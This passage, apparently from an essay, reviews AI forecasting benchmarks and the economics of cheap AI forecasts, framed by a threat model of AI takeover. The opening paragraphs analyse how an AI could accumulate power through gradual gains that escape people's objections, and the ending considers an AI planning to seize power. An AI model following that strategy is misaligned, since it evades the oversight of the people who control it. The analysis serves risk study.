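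Gaining power gradually avoids some of these problems. Suppose an AI system needs 50 small gains, and there is a 1 percent chance that people notice and object to each one. If the system loses only the gains people object to, it loses half a gain on average. If any objection leads people to shut the system down, it has about a 40 percent chance of losing everything. Gradual gains therefore let the system correct its mistakes only as long as people respond to each gain separately and in proportion.

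People might also tolerate 40 small gains and then react strongly to the next. To avoid this, the system would have to guess how much they will accept, though it could use mild complaints as a sign to slow down. It would also need restraint, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described models that had pursued their tasks recklessly.

The gradual route requires the least foresight when people hand over control themselves, as in the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, because nobody has to choose a moment to attack. But the route is slow, which gives people years to notice the trend and change the rules.

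### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction and the record since

The argument so far has assumed that AI forecasts no better than people. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think most of the remaining error in such forecasts comes from chance and that people are already close to the limit. They admit that their prediction is imprecise, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human faults such as poorly calibrated probabilities.

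The closest test so far comes from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform that regularly compares AI systems, or bots, with ten professional forecasters chosen for their track records. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) covers the spring round, in which both sides answered the same 99 questions on subjects from elections to gasoline prices. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered near the end of that period without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one, and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on other questions.

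*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's average score against the professionals in each round. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. A score of 0 is a tie, and a score of −20 means that the bots gave the outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did.

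| Round | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the summer was far too small to distinguish from chance, with a p-value of 0.935. The p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the test could have missed a moderate lead for either team. Among individuals, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

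AI has done better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI system won the cup for the first time in September 2026, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. The scoring also rewarded forecasts that were close to the truth for the longest time, which should favor software that checks the news constantly and may have contributed to the win.

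A third comparison is more disputed. ForecastBench tests AI systems on questions generated from data series, such as share prices, and on questions taken from prediction platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it used a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI forecasts on other questions. It acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable over time.

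Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. It also objects that some AI systems may have copied the market. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown. Both objections are reasonable, although Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer. It also cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead has since nearly disappeared.

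No AI system has clearly beaten a team of trained people, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. But the gap closed quickly, and we would expect a tie in 2026 whether AI has reached a limit or is about to overtake people. Scott Alexander, in the Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will become much better than the best human forecasters.

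Alexander responds there to Daniel Reeves, who defends the idea of a limit. A 2010 study that Reeves co-wrote found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent on sports and 6 percent on film revenues. Alexander answers that sports leagues try hard to make games unpredictable, so even a large improvement in forecasting skill looks small there. In the sports data, the market's advantage over the better statistical model was half as large as the benefit of knowing the teams' win-loss records. Alexander's reply weakens Reeves's evidence but doesn't show how much forecasting could still improve.

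Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limit, AI has come close to it at a much lower price. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, the Hindustan Times reports, while the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

### Turning labor into forecasts

Part of AI's progress in forecasting comes from how quickly it can do research. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He used to think AI would struggle because its judgment is generally worse than a person's. He now thinks people often rely on judgment because a proper analysis would take too long. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election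 board, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the pope's travels.

The top system on ForecastBench, from Cassi AI, works in a similar way. It splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability.

Forecasting companies can also use repetition. A person can't forget how last year's election ended, but a company can give a model only the information that was available before the election and ask it to forecast the result. It can then change the instructions and try again as often as it likes. This lets the company check forecasts quickly, at least for events that have already happened, but the test isn't valid if the model has already learned the outcome.

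To see how much extra labor can achieve, divide the average squared error of a forecast into three parts:

$$V = N + M + \frac{R}{k}.$$

$N$ is the error from chance, which no forecaster can remove. $M$ is the error from misunderstandings that all the copies share. $R$ is the error from incomplete research, and it shrinks as the amount of research, $k$, grows. If $N$ is 60, $M$ is 10 and $R$ is 30, ten times as much research reduces the total error from 100 to 73, and a thousand times as much reduces it only to about 70. Better judgment could also reduce $M$, which more copies of the same model can't do.

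Adding more bots or spending more money doesn't guarantee better forecasts. In the tournament results, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, much worse than the team of ten. Many of the added bots were presumably weaker, and even good bots make correlated errors, which limits how many independent opinions they provide. Jeffrey Liang, whose bot won the Metaculus Cup, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

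A cheaper forecast can be valuable even if it is no more accurate, because people can afford to use it for smaller decisions. If a forecast improves the result of a decision by 1 percent, it is worth buying at $10,000 only when more than $1 million is at stake. At $5, it is worth buying when more than $500 is at stake. A company that used to buy forecasts of this quality for a few decisions could then use them for thousands of routine ones.

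Cheap labor is a structural advantage that can raise forecasting skill as well as substitute for it. A calculation that holds skill fixed therefore underestimates the labor's value.

Some people already earn money from AI forecasts. A founder of Preseen used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical user could earn. FutureSearch's AI has gained 6 percent since June on a starting portfolio of $100,000.

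Such profits will shrink as more traders use similar systems. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Preseen's other founder says that hedge funds have been the quickest to buy AI forecasts and that AI will soon dominate the prediction markets.

### Forecasts that a strategist would need

The tournaments test only some of the forecasts that matter for these decisions. Metaculus Cup forecasts extend about four months ahead, while ordering a data center requires a forecast one or two years ahead and a long-term strategy may require one for a decade. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that humans still have an advantage in forecasting years ahead, but that good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously.

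Decisions also depend on what will happen *if* the agent acts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's experts thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions and were preparing a new test.

Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker. Suppose companies tend to cut prices when they expect a recession. A forecaster could correctly predict lower profits whenever a company cuts its prices, even though the price cut didn't cause the drop. Cheap AI labor may help separate the effect of the price cut from that of the recession, because it makes it affordable to forecast many combinations of factors. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, which an AI system could forecast for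 about $5,000, at $5 each. Human superforecasters would charge more than $10 million for the same forecasts. At least one company tries something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works.

The Forecasting Research Institute plans to study causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcome differs, which they can't do with a real country.

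The best human forecasters and the best AI systems have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI has since solved one. Some experts see this as a single large error that affected many related questions, while others suspect forecasters rely too much on past rates of change. Either way, AI forecasts offer limited help with Amodei's problem, since the demand for computing power depends partly on how quickly AI improves.

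An AI system planning to seize power would need to predict what would happen if it took a particular action while people tried to stop it. No forecasting tournament has tested AI on questions like this.
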